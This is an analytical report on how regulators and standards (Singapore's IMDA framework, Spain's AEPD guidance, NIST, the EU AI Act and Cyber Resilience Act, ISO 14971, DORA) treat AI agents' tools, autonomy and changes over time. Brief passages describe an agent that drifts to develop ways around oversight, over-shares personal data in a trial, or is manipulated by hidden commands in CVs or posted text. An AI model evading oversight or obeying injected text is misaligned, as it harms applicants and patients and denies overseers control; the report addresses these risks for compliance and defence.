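Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its framework for agents in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. For the recruitment agent, that is mainly the employer, whereas the AI Act places most duties on the software company.

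IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy. In its list of risk factors, access to sensitive data, the ability to change data and irreversible actions make harm more severe, while autonomy and complex tasks make it more likely. This division is useful, but autonomy can also make harm more severe, because an unattended agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

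The main advice is to set limits before deployment. An agent should get only the tools and data it needs, follow a fixed procedure where the task has one, and be easy to take offline. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt.

One of its case studies shows how a company can turn this into autonomy levels for individual actions. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT support request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, without an engineer. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and treats them as fully reversible, although withdrawing access from the wrong person doesn't undo what that person has already read.

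IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and for any others that the user chooses. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, so sending a rejection letter would need approval even though it counts as non-destructive under the Model Context Protocol's labels. Organisations should also check the approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If no approver is available, the software should block the action.

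Another case study covers X0PA, which sells recruitment agents. People approve the agents' shortlists and final selections, and X0PA trains recruiters to expect that an agent may misread an unusual career path, a risk similar to the career-gap hazard in the recruitment example. The case study doesn't report how often recruiters overrule the agent, which IMDA recommends measuring, so readers can't tell from it whether the approval step works.

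IMDA suggests testing whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. It also suggests examining the whole workflow and repeating runs with small variations. IMDA gives no pass mark or number of runs, whereas the AI Act requires providers to set thresholds in advance. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, IMDA was preparing separate guidance on testing agents.

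Two tests in the framework would be easy to adapt. The consultancy Knovel tested a property company's agent with seven user accounts across four business areas, using indirect questions to see whether a restricted account could get information from another area. In a trial with Google, Singapore's government agencies gave an agent personal details and asked it to apply for social assistance. In many cases, the agent included details the application did not need.

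### Spain's guidance on personal data

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance creates no new duties, but the GDPR is binding. Including unnecessary personal details can breach it, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

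The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) addresses controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on their behalf. In recruitment, the employer is usually the controller and the software company a processor. The AEPD assesses each use of personal data separately, and one agent may serve several uses. An employer that used the recruitment agent for vacancies and later for promotions would have two uses to assess, even if the software were the same. Adding an agent to an existing process will often change the processing enough that compliance must be reassessed, according to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026).

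The AEPD's suggested measures for tools include a list of approved services, checks on the values an agent passes to a tool and on what the tool returns, and compulsory human supervision for tools with a greater impact. For autonomy, the AEPD suggests choosing a level for each use of data, making actions reversible and limiting the number of steps an agent can take. It also recommends separating or switching off memory, which matters if an agent might carry one applicant's details into another vacancy.

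The guidance includes a "Rule of 2", named after a security rule Meta proposed in 2025. Meta's rule uses the three conditions of the lethal trifecta, but widens external communication to include changing things. An unsupervised agent should meet at most two of the conditions, so the recruitment agent, which meets all three, would need human supervision.

The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor as a separate threat. This supports the concern that a recruiter may take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

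Article 22 of the GDPR makes that concern a legal problem for the employer, because it restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the agent's ranking could be the automated decision even though a recruiter clicks "approve" on the shortlist, and the employer would find it hard to argue otherwise if the recruiter never opens the other 192 files.

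### The US standards initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that is generally voluntary. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on securing AI agents, including the threats they face and ways to restrict and monitor the environments they run in. In February the center launched a wider programme, which NIST describes in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

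According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also published a concept paper on identity and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance. The last comment period closed on 2 April 2026.

Identity matters for records because when a recruiter and an agent share an account, the log doesn't show which of them sent a letter. These early documents mostly gathered views and did not specify which tools a provider should restrict or how many test runs to complete. Their focus on security also leaves out problems such as biased ranking. They may still affect practice, since the law firm Pillsbury expects that the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and financial supervision.

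### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, binds manufacturers of products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. It covers standalone software whether or not the use is high-risk, so it can cover a programming agent that needs no conformity assessment under the AI Act. Coverage also depends on how the software is delivered. The Cyber Resilience Act would cover a recruitment agent that employers install, but probably not one that exists only as a website.

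Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, ship products with secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can get in and provide security updates. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. It resembles a tool manifest, but for the recruitment agent it would list the code library that connects to the calendar service, whereas the manifest would list the service itself and what the agent can change there. The Act does not define levels of autonomy, but a default setting that let text from a web page trigger unapproved e-mails would be hard to defend as secure.

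Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap on security. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that a high-risk system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness. Both laws cover a hidden command in a CV, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a ranking that penalises career gaps with no attacker involved.

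### What the 2026 amendment changed for products under sector law

The amendment also changed how the AI Act works alongside older product laws. It moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and it lets the Commission limit specific duties for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The Commission may do this only where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027. It will probably find more overlap in safety analysis than in checks for bias, because product laws mainly concern physical injury.

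If a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, its provider now follows the assessment procedure in the product law. An agent that prioritises emergency patients could fall under both, since Annex III lists emergency triage and the agent may also be a medical device. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act's risk and quality management with what manufacturers already do. Notified bodies that already work under a product law can assess AI requirements for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

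Medical devices are still in Section A but may follow machinery out of it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to require it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to settle how the two laws fit together mainly through the revision of device law. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report. Until the law changes, AI devices that need assessment by a notified body remain high-risk.

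### A clinical agent

In either case, a device manufacturer will need a risk analysis, and most follow ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. The standard is voluntary, but regulators widely accept it as a way to comply with device law.

Suppose a hospital agent reads blood test results for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. It proposes dose changes, books the next test and messages the patient. Its risk analysis begins with the intended use, which under ISO 14971 typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the users, the setting and how the device works. A suitable statement might be "for adults on long-term warfarin, used by specialist nurses in outpatient clinics, who confirm every dose change". The last clause states the automation boundary. If the agent also had a tool that could change prescriptions without a nurse's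 confirmation, the tool list would contradict the intended use.

The manufacturer then traces each hazard to possible harm. A common method, which ISO 14971 illustrates, splits the probability of harm into P₁, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂, the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agent proposes a dangerously high dose in 1 of 500 reviews and nurses miss one in five of these errors. P₁ is then 1/500 × 1/5 = 1/2,500. If 1 in 50 such overdoses causes serious bleeding, the probability of harm is 1/2,500 × 1/50, or 1 in 125,000 reviews. Without the nurse's approval, it would be 1 in 25,000, so the added autonomy would make the agent five times as likely to cause serious bleeding, even with the same model.

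The nurses' error rate therefore needs evidence too. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify both that it has implemented a control and that the control is effective, so adding an "approve" button would not be enough. If the manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, as will often be the case with new agents, it lists the possible consequences and uses those to evaluate and control the risk. This is more honest than inventing a figure. After release, the manufacturer has to collect information from use and revisit the analysis.

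Regulators have mostly addressed AI devices in general. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration's digital health advisers met in November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI. In the EU, the notified-body code that mentions agentic AI sets no special test for manufacturers of clinical agents.

### A bank's agent and its suppliers

IMDA's framework describes an agent system at Bank of Singapore that reads customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. The system starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and staff review its work at critical points and approve the final memo. These limits address wrong decisions by the agent, but a bank also depends on the companies that supply the model, the tools and the computers.

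An EU bank running the same system would have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires a bank to keep a register of its contracts for outside technology services. A tool that an employee connected under standard online terms could easily be missing from the register, so comparing it with the agent's tool manifest would be a good check.

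If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, conditions on subcontracting, and a plan for leaving the supplier. These may be difficult to arrange when the supplier relies on a model company that rents computers from a cloud provider. EU supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, but the bank keeps its own duties.

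DORA requires resilience testing, and some larger firms must undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. For the wealth memo, one useful test would be to cut off the model for a day and see whether staff could write the memos themselves. IMDA warns that people may lose this ability as agents take over routine work.

Resilience rules give little assurance that the memos are right, because a system can be online all year and still misread tax returns. Model-risk rules address that problem. US regulators set out the approach in 2011, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own version, supervisory statement SS1/23, for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital needs. Supervisors can enforce the statement's expectations indirectly. Banks should list their models, grade them by importance and complexity, and have people independent of the developers validate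 them. They should also hold a supplier's model to the same standards as their own, which is hard when the supplier discloses little about how the model was trained.

SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative output, so an agent that drafts memos could count as one. But validating the language model alone would miss errors from its tools, such as a search that retrieves an outdated company report, so the bank would do better to validate the whole workflow. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents.

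### Different meanings of risk

Model-risk rules mainly protect the bank from financial loss, legal breaches and damage to its reputation, while the AI Act concerns harm to the people a system affects. An agent that wrongly refuses loans to a small group of reliable borrowers might cost the bank almost nothing but seriously harm those borrowers.

The AI Act allows for this difference by letting a bank that provides a high-risk system meet most of the Act's quality management duties through the internal governance rules it already follows. The exceptions are the duties covering the risk management system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

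ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Organisations assess this risk in relation to their own objectives. The standard also requires a separate assessment of the effects on society and on individuals such as applicants. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system and doesn't show that a particular agent meets the AI Act's requirements.

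ISO 14971 is closer to the AI Act, since both combine the probability of harm with its severity. The standard's definition of harm covers health, property and the environment but does not expressly include fundamental rights. If the warfarin agent revealed a patient's diagnosis to their employer without affecting treatment, that would be a serious harm under the AI Act, but a manufacturer could miss it in a narrow ISO 14971 analysis.

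### One body of evidence for several regimes

A company can record most facts about an agent once and reuse them under several regimes. A tool manifest with enforced permissions would help with the AI Act's technical documentation, the AEPD's list of approved services and a bank's supplier register. A test showing that the mail gateway blocks misaddressed letters is relevant to product safety, privacy and security. The company still has to assess those facts separately under each regime's definition of risk.

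Reporting deadlines also differ between laws. Suppose the recruitment agent sends an applicant's medical details to a stranger. The same action trace could support each report. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the event is a serious incident under the AI Act, the software company will have up to 15 days to report it once those rules apply. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a warning within 24 hours only if someone actively exploited a vulnerability or the event was a severe security incident.

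| Regime | Binding? | Main risk | Tools and autonomy | Tests and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Harm to people's health, safety and rights | Connected software; oversight suited to autonomy | Thresholds set in advance; technical file and logs |
| Singapore framework | No | Harm from the agent's actions | Minimum access; approval checkpoints | Tests of tool calls and workflows; protected logs |
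| GDPR and AEPD guidance | GDPR yes, guidance no | Harm to people whose data the agent uses | Approved services; autonomy set for each use of data | Validation tests; processing records |
| NIST initiative | No | Security failures | Agent identity and access under study | No set tests or records in its early documents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Loss or disruption from security incidents | Secure defaults; no autonomy scale | Security tests; component list |
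| Device law and ISO 14971 | Law yes, standard no | Harm to health, property or the environment | Covered through intended use and hazard analysis | Proof that controls work; risk management file |
| DORA | Yes, for EU financial firms | Disruption to financial services | Supplier controls; no autonomy scale | Resilience tests; contract register |
| UK model-risk statement | Supervisory expectations | Harm to the bank | Depends on the model's use and importance | Independent validation; model list |
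| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Effects on the organisation's objectives, with a separate impact assessment for people | Set by the organisation's policies | Management-system audit; impact assessments |

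## When does a changed tool or autonomy level require a new assessment?

A changed tool or autonomy level requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which depends largely on what the provider's first assessment covered. Suppose the recruitment agent has a switch for sending rejections automatically. If the provider assessed the agent with the switch on, an employer that later turns it on is using a setting the provider has already examined. If the provider never considered that setting, turning it on may require a new assessment.

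### The definition and its exception

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after the system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The 2026 amendment changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

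Read literally, "affected" includes improvements, so a new model that ranks applicants more fairly also affects compliance. However, requiring a new assessment for every improvement would discourage providers from making them. *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act more loosely covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital cannot override an article, but "may affect" is the safer working test, because a provider that waits for proof of a problem will already have exposed applicants to it.

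Interpretations of the AI Act also differ on whether a planned change of purpose requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies the condition "not foreseen or planned" both to changes that affect compliance and to changes of purpose. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency, applies it only to changes that affect compliance, so any change of purpose would require a new assessment. The disagreement matters less than it seems, since a provider that planned a second purpose and assessed the agent for it has already done that assessment.

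Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified high-risk system, even if the current deployer keeps using it and nobody sells it again. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them.

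The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include an agent that keeps notes, even if its model never changes. A new model version fits the exception less well, because the supplier has replaced the model rather than the agent adapting itself. To cover a new version, a provider would rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), which are not limited to learning systems.

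The burden of a new assessment varies widely. The recruitment agent's provider would repeat its own internal control. A manufacturer of a clinical agent may need a notified body, and AESIA reports that assessments of medical devices in Spain have taken 6 to 12 months on average and are now reaching 18 months. If the model's supplier releases a new version every few months, the manufacturer cannot wait that long each time.

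The same question matters for agents on sale before the high-risk rules apply, because their exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

### The Blue Guide's test for software

The concept comes from older product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide of 2022. The guide is not binding, but authorities rely on it heavily. Its test for software updates has three conditions, all of which must hold:

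| Question | Blue Guide | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change anticipated? | The update alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate | The provider did not foresee or plan the change |
| What must differ? | The hazard has changed or the risk has increased | Compliance is affected, or the intended purpose has changed |
| Must the product reach users again? | Yes, someone makes it available or puts it into service | No, continued use is enough |

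The AI Act's test is therefore broader. An update that lowers the risk does not meet the Blue Guide's second condition but could still affect compliance with the Act.

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test suits separate software updates but not an agent whose behaviour shifts continuously. They note that it is unclear whether such an agent has been made available again, since no new version has been released. Article 43(4) settles this point for high-risk AI by covering continued use, but it does not define when a gradual shift becomes "a change".

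Under the Blue Guide, manufacturers also need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, and an update that does not affect compliance can count as maintenance. If a new calendar service did require a new assessment of the recruitment agent, the provider could reuse its tests of the ranking.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act, and the Commission's draft guidance on it offers more specific questions for assessing a change. According to CERRE, these include whether an update introduces new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The questions work well for tools but cover only security. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines for the AI Act.

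### Five changes to the recruitment agent

Suppose the agent had four tools, needed a recruiter's approval for shortlists and messages, and kept no memory between applicants when the provider assessed it. Suppose also that the provider had planned none of the following changes.

A new model version is the most common change and one of the hardest to classify. It can alter every score the agent gives, and the provider measured all the agent's error rates on the old version. The recital suggests that a new operating system can be a substantial modification, so a new model surely can be too. However, the agent's purpose, tools and limits stay the same, the new version may be better, and requiring a new assessment for every version could leave providers using outdated models with known weaknesses.

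The case for reassessment is stronger here because the provider did not plan for new versions. If it had, and had set tests in advance, a version that passed them could reasonably count as foreseen. Equal accuracy would not show that little has changed, because two versions that each misjudge 10% of applicants will disagree about 20% of them if they misjudge different applicants.

Even a permitted update can weaken human oversight. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. For example, recruiters who have learned that an agent undervalues foreign qualifications may correct for it by hand. If an update fixes the fault without their knowledge, their corrections will overvalue those qualifications. The paper proposes telling users only about changes above a set threshold, since notices about every update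 would overwhelm them.

A change of calendar supplier should not trigger a new assessment if the new tool works within the same enforced limits, but it probably should if the tool opens a second route for messages to applicants. After the change, the agent still reads free times and books interviews, and the ranking stays the same. However, a different company now receives applicants' data, and its tool may have effects that its description omits. For instance, many calendar services e-mail invitations automatically. If the new one does, text written by the agent could reach applicants without passing through the mail gateway where recruiters approve messages.

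Adding a social-media search tool would probably be a substantial modification, even though the agent already searches the web, the new tool is read-only and the purpose is still recruitment. The tool could show the agent an applicant's religion, politics, pregnancy or illness, and read-only access does not prevent the harm from revealing this information. Anyone can also post text on social media to manipulate the agent. The provider's hazard analysis covered only searches for employers and qualifications. In a comparable example, CERRE considers reassessment likely when an employer extends a recruitment system to internal promotions, feeds it staff data and adds video analysis.

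Letting the agent send rejections without approval changes no tool and may not change any code, but it removes a control that the provider relied on to keep the risk acceptable, and it bears directly on Article 14. The provider should therefore reassess the agent unless it assessed the automatic setting from the start. It could argue that removing the approval step may barely raise the risk if recruiters spend only nine seconds on each letter, but that would mean its original assessment relied on a control that did not work.

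If the agent keeps memory across candidates, one application can influence how it ranks the next. The provider's file lists the absence of memory as the control for this hazard, so switching memory on removes the control. The case against reassessment is stronger for limited memory, such as a record of which hours a recruiter prefers for interviews. A provider could also have assessed memory in advance under the exception for learning systems, in which case each new note would not be a modification. This provider did not, so memory that can affect the ranking needs a new assessment.

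CERRE is more cautious about treating changes as substantial and recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rule. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, supported or gave input to its series of papers. The concern that requiring new assessments could discourage improvements is still reasonable, and the Blue Guide partly addresses it by allowing tests to be reused.

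### When behaviour changes without an update

Some agents change without anyone installing anything. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases.

An agent's adaptation is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. This can include choosing tools from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session and retrieving documents. For example, the recruitment agent is working as designed if it searches the web twice for one applicant and not at all for another.

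Continued learning may count as a substantial modification. For example, an agent might retrain its model on recruiters' past decisions and learn their biases. The need for a new assessment depends on whether the provider foresaw and tested this learning.

Emergent drift is the hardest case. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, build up memory that shifts its behaviour, or develop ways around oversight, and no single step has to look like a change. To detect drift, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and having a written procedure for deciding when a difference is substantial.

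The conclusion that untraceable drift keeps a high-risk agent from meeting the Act's requirements is convincing if nobody can detect the drift, because the provider would have no basis for claiming that the agent still conforms. It is less convincing if the provider can detect a change but cannot explain it. Suppose a monthly test shows that scores for applicants with career gaps have fallen. The provider can suspend the ranking or restore an earlier state before it knows the cause, and the Act does not require a causal explanation of every score.

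Limits outside the model also reduce the problem of drift. A mail gateway that blocks unapproved letters will keep blocking them however the agent drifts, but no similar limit protects the ranking. An agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and no memory has few ways to drift. Its behaviour would change mainly if its inputs changed or the supplier altered a model it hosts.

The paper also wrongly describes its conclusion as the current legal position. It dates from April 2026, before the amendment fixed the final dates. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the conclusion is useful as a guide to what providers should prepare to show, but it does not keep any agent off the market.

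### Measuring drift

There is little good evidence on how much agents drift in real use. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that introduces an Agent Stability Index for systems of several agents and distinguishes drift in meaning, in coordination between agents and in behaviour. They take the study as evidence that drift is measurable and does not progress steadily. But Rath's results come from simulation and theoretical modelling, so they are weak evidence of how often real products drift. Nannini and colleagues also write that there are almost no validated methods for evaluating agents.

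In Anthropic's data, experienced users of its programming agent chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. This comparison may overstate how much individuals change, because users who distrust the agent may stop using it before becoming experienced. It still suggests that an agent's autonomy in practice can move away from the level the provider assessed, even if the software stays the same.

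A provider can measure its agent's drift with a replay test. Each month, it runs the same saved applications through the current agent, several times each to allow for random variation, and compares the scores with those from the original assessment. If the replay scores change, something in the agent or its services has changed. If real shortlists change but the replay scores don't, the applicants or vacancies have probably changed. The test also needs saved copies of the web pages, since a live search could return something new.

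Replay can miss problems that appear only in new kinds of application, so the provider also needs to monitor real results. Small effects take time to detect. Suppose the assessed agent shortlisted 10% of applicants with career gaps, and drift has halved this to 5%. The provider would need results for about 185 such applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If one applicant in ten has a career gap, that means about 1,850 applications. A provider that handles 50,000 applications a year would collect them in two weeks, but an employer with 2,000 a year would need 11 months.

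Whether a system counts as changed also depends on what is measured. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to clinicians, many of whom think it is no longer the same system. Ferrario proposes treating a system as the same only if it keeps its function, its set of requirements and its overall level of performance against them. This test is clearer than asking whether a system "feels" different, but gains in some requirements can offset a serious decline in another, leaving the overall level unchanged.

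### Tools found while the agent runs

Some agents can search a directory and connect to a tool that nobody listed beforehand. If the recruitment agent could do this, it might find a service for checking Portuguese nursing qualifications, use it for one applicant and never call it again.

Treating every such discovery as a substantial modification is unworkable. If the agent found a new tool for one application in 200, a provider handling 50,000 applications a year would need 250 assessments, each completed while an applicant waited. But if these discoveries never counted as modifications, because the provider designed the agent to look for tools, a provider could write "the agent may use any suitable tool" in its file and treat even the social-media search as foreseen, and the risk could grow without anyone assessing it.

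A better reading is that a provider has foreseen a new tool only if it assessed the rule the agent uses to admit tools, including what an admitted tool can access and do. If the rule admits any tool, the assessor has nothing specific to test. On this reading, using a new tool that the rule allows is anticipated adaptation, but loosening the rule may require a new assessment.

### Classes, fingerprints and thresholds

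The provider could write this rule as a list of approved tool classes. One class might be "services that take the name of a qualification and return whether it is valid". Software would remove the applicant's name from each query and accept only "yes", "no" or "unknown" in reply. The provider can test those limits once instead of repeating the test for each service the agent finds.

Approved classes work poorly if the agent sorts tools by their descriptions. At the 11% mismatch rate that Shi and colleagues found, an agent that admitted 20 random tools would have about a 90% chance of admitting at least one mismatched tool. The classes therefore need limits that the software enforces. They also need rules for combinations, since two classes that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

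A configuration fingerprint takes the opposite approach and allows no unapproved change. Erik P proposes it in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The fingerprint extends the idea of hashing a tool manifest to the model, the surrounding software and the settings. Before each high-impact action, separate software compares the running agent's fingerprint with the approved one and blocks the action if they differ. It also blocks any tool that is not on the manifest. This is one person's proposal, and its author has filed related patent applications.

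A matching fingerprint is good evidence that nobody has changed the recorded parts, but it does not show whether a supplier has altered a model under the same name or changed the code behind an unchanged tool definition. Including the agent's notes in the fingerprint means that every new note stops the agent, but leaving them out allows the agent's behaviour to drift without changing the fingerprint. A mismatch also does not show how important a change is, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions and removing an approval rule both change the fingerprint.

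Providers can directly address whether a change is important by setting drift thresholds, which specify in advance how far a result may move before someone must review the agent. One example is a two-point fall in scores for applicants with career gaps. This works only for effects the provider thought to measure, and more measures bring more false alarms. With 20 measures checked weekly, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider should expect about ten false alarms a year. After investigating these, staff may take later alarms less seriously.

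Several small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them crossing the threshold for a new assessment. If the provider compares each update only with the version before it, six updates that each lower accuracy by half a point will lower it by three points in total without triggering a two-point limit. Comparing every version with the one originally assessed avoids this problem. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether small updates have together become substantial, though it acknowledges the extra work.

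In the same agent, the fingerprint can show that the fixed parts are unchanged, the classes can limit what varies at run time, and the thresholds can catch effects that the other two miss. None of these methods settles whether the law requires a new assessment, so the provider still needs someone with the authority to stop the agent and order one.

### What carries over from US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

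Under the FDA's original framework for AI software, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make and sets out the methods and controls that will keep the device safe and effective as it makes them. Monitoring in real use accompanies the plan. The FDA's later guidance also calls for assessing the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

Pairing each permitted change with limits, a test and a fallback would work well for many agents. Part of a plan for the recruitment agent might read:

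| Permitted change | Limits | Test before use | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Same tools, instructions and approval rules | All the original thresholds, and a comparison of each test applicant's score with the assessed version | Keep the old version, or suspend the ranking if the supplier withdraws it |
| New calendar supplier | Can read free times and create events, but cannot message applicants | Attempts to exceed each limit, and a check of all outgoing traffic | Keep the old supplier |
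| Memory of interview hours | Fixed format, with no information about applicants and no access from the ranking | Replay with and without the stored hours | Clear the memory and switch it off |

The plan has no row for social-media searches or rejections without approval, because each would introduce hazards the provider has not assessed. A plan like this would be hard to write for an agent that may look for any tool, since the provider could not say in advance what to test.

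Under US device law, the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. The recruitment agent's provider would instead write its own plan and approve it through internal control, so it would have an incentive to make the permitted changes as broad as possible. An authority that later examines the file should give little weight to an entry such as "may add further tools", which identifies no specific change or test.

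A broader assessment also requires more testing if the provider tests every configuration it covers. Three model versions, two calendar suppliers and two approval settings make 12 configurations. At 3,000 test runs each, that is 36,000 runs, though the provider can avoid many of these runs by testing the mail gateway and the calendar limits separately from the ranking.

Medical software also often has a clearer standard of success. A manufacturer can compare a scan reader's output with a later diagnosis, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The recruitment plan therefore has to rely more on comparing scores between applications, such as those that differ only in a career gap.

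Even with a good plan, an update can have unforeseen effects on other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring system gets a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. A separate system uses those scores to set its alarm levels, and its performance may worsen even though it hasn't changed. The recruitment agent could cause a similar problem if an employer's own software invites everyone who scores above 70 to an interview. A new model version that ranks applicants just as well but scores them five points lower would exclude some who would previously have been invited. The provider should therefore warn employers before the scoring scale changes, even when the update falls within its plan.

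## Where does the assessed system end when its purpose is open and its parts belong to others?

Unlike the recruitment agent, an office agent sold for general work may have no stated purpose and no single company responsible for it. It can summarise meeting notes and screen job applicants with the same model and much the same tools. Risk analysis starts from a system's intended purpose because that shows whom the system could harm, and these two uses affect different people in very different ways.

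Suppose an employer buys such an agent to summarise notes, search files and draft e-mail. Its personnel department then connects the agent to the applicant database, using a connector that the database company runs. A recruiter asks for the five best applicants for a vacancy, and the agent replies with five names. The agent is now doing high-risk work under Annex III, but nobody has assessed it for that use. Whether the agent's provider or the employer should have assessed it depends largely on how the provider described its product.

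### When a general agent counts as high-risk

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because users can choose any purpose. The fullest official answer is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for consultation until 23 July. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the AI Act, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

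Under the draft, a system is not high-risk merely because it can do high-risk work. But if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A capable office agent can screen job applicants, and it is reasonably foreseeable that someone will use it that way, so a provider that markets one for any task and says nothing about recruitment probably has a high-risk product.

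A disclaimer works only if the limits it sets on use are clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material, including the instructions, contracts and advertising. An exclusion in the terms of service fails if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

| What the office agent's provider publishes | Likely status under the draft | Who should assess applicant screening |
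|---|---|---|
| "Handles any office task", with no exclusions | High-risk from the start | The provider |
| Terms that exclude recruitment, and a sales video of a manager ranking applicants | High-risk from the start | The provider |
| The same clear exclusion everywhere, and no examples of screening | Not high-risk as sold | The employer, before it uses the agent this way |

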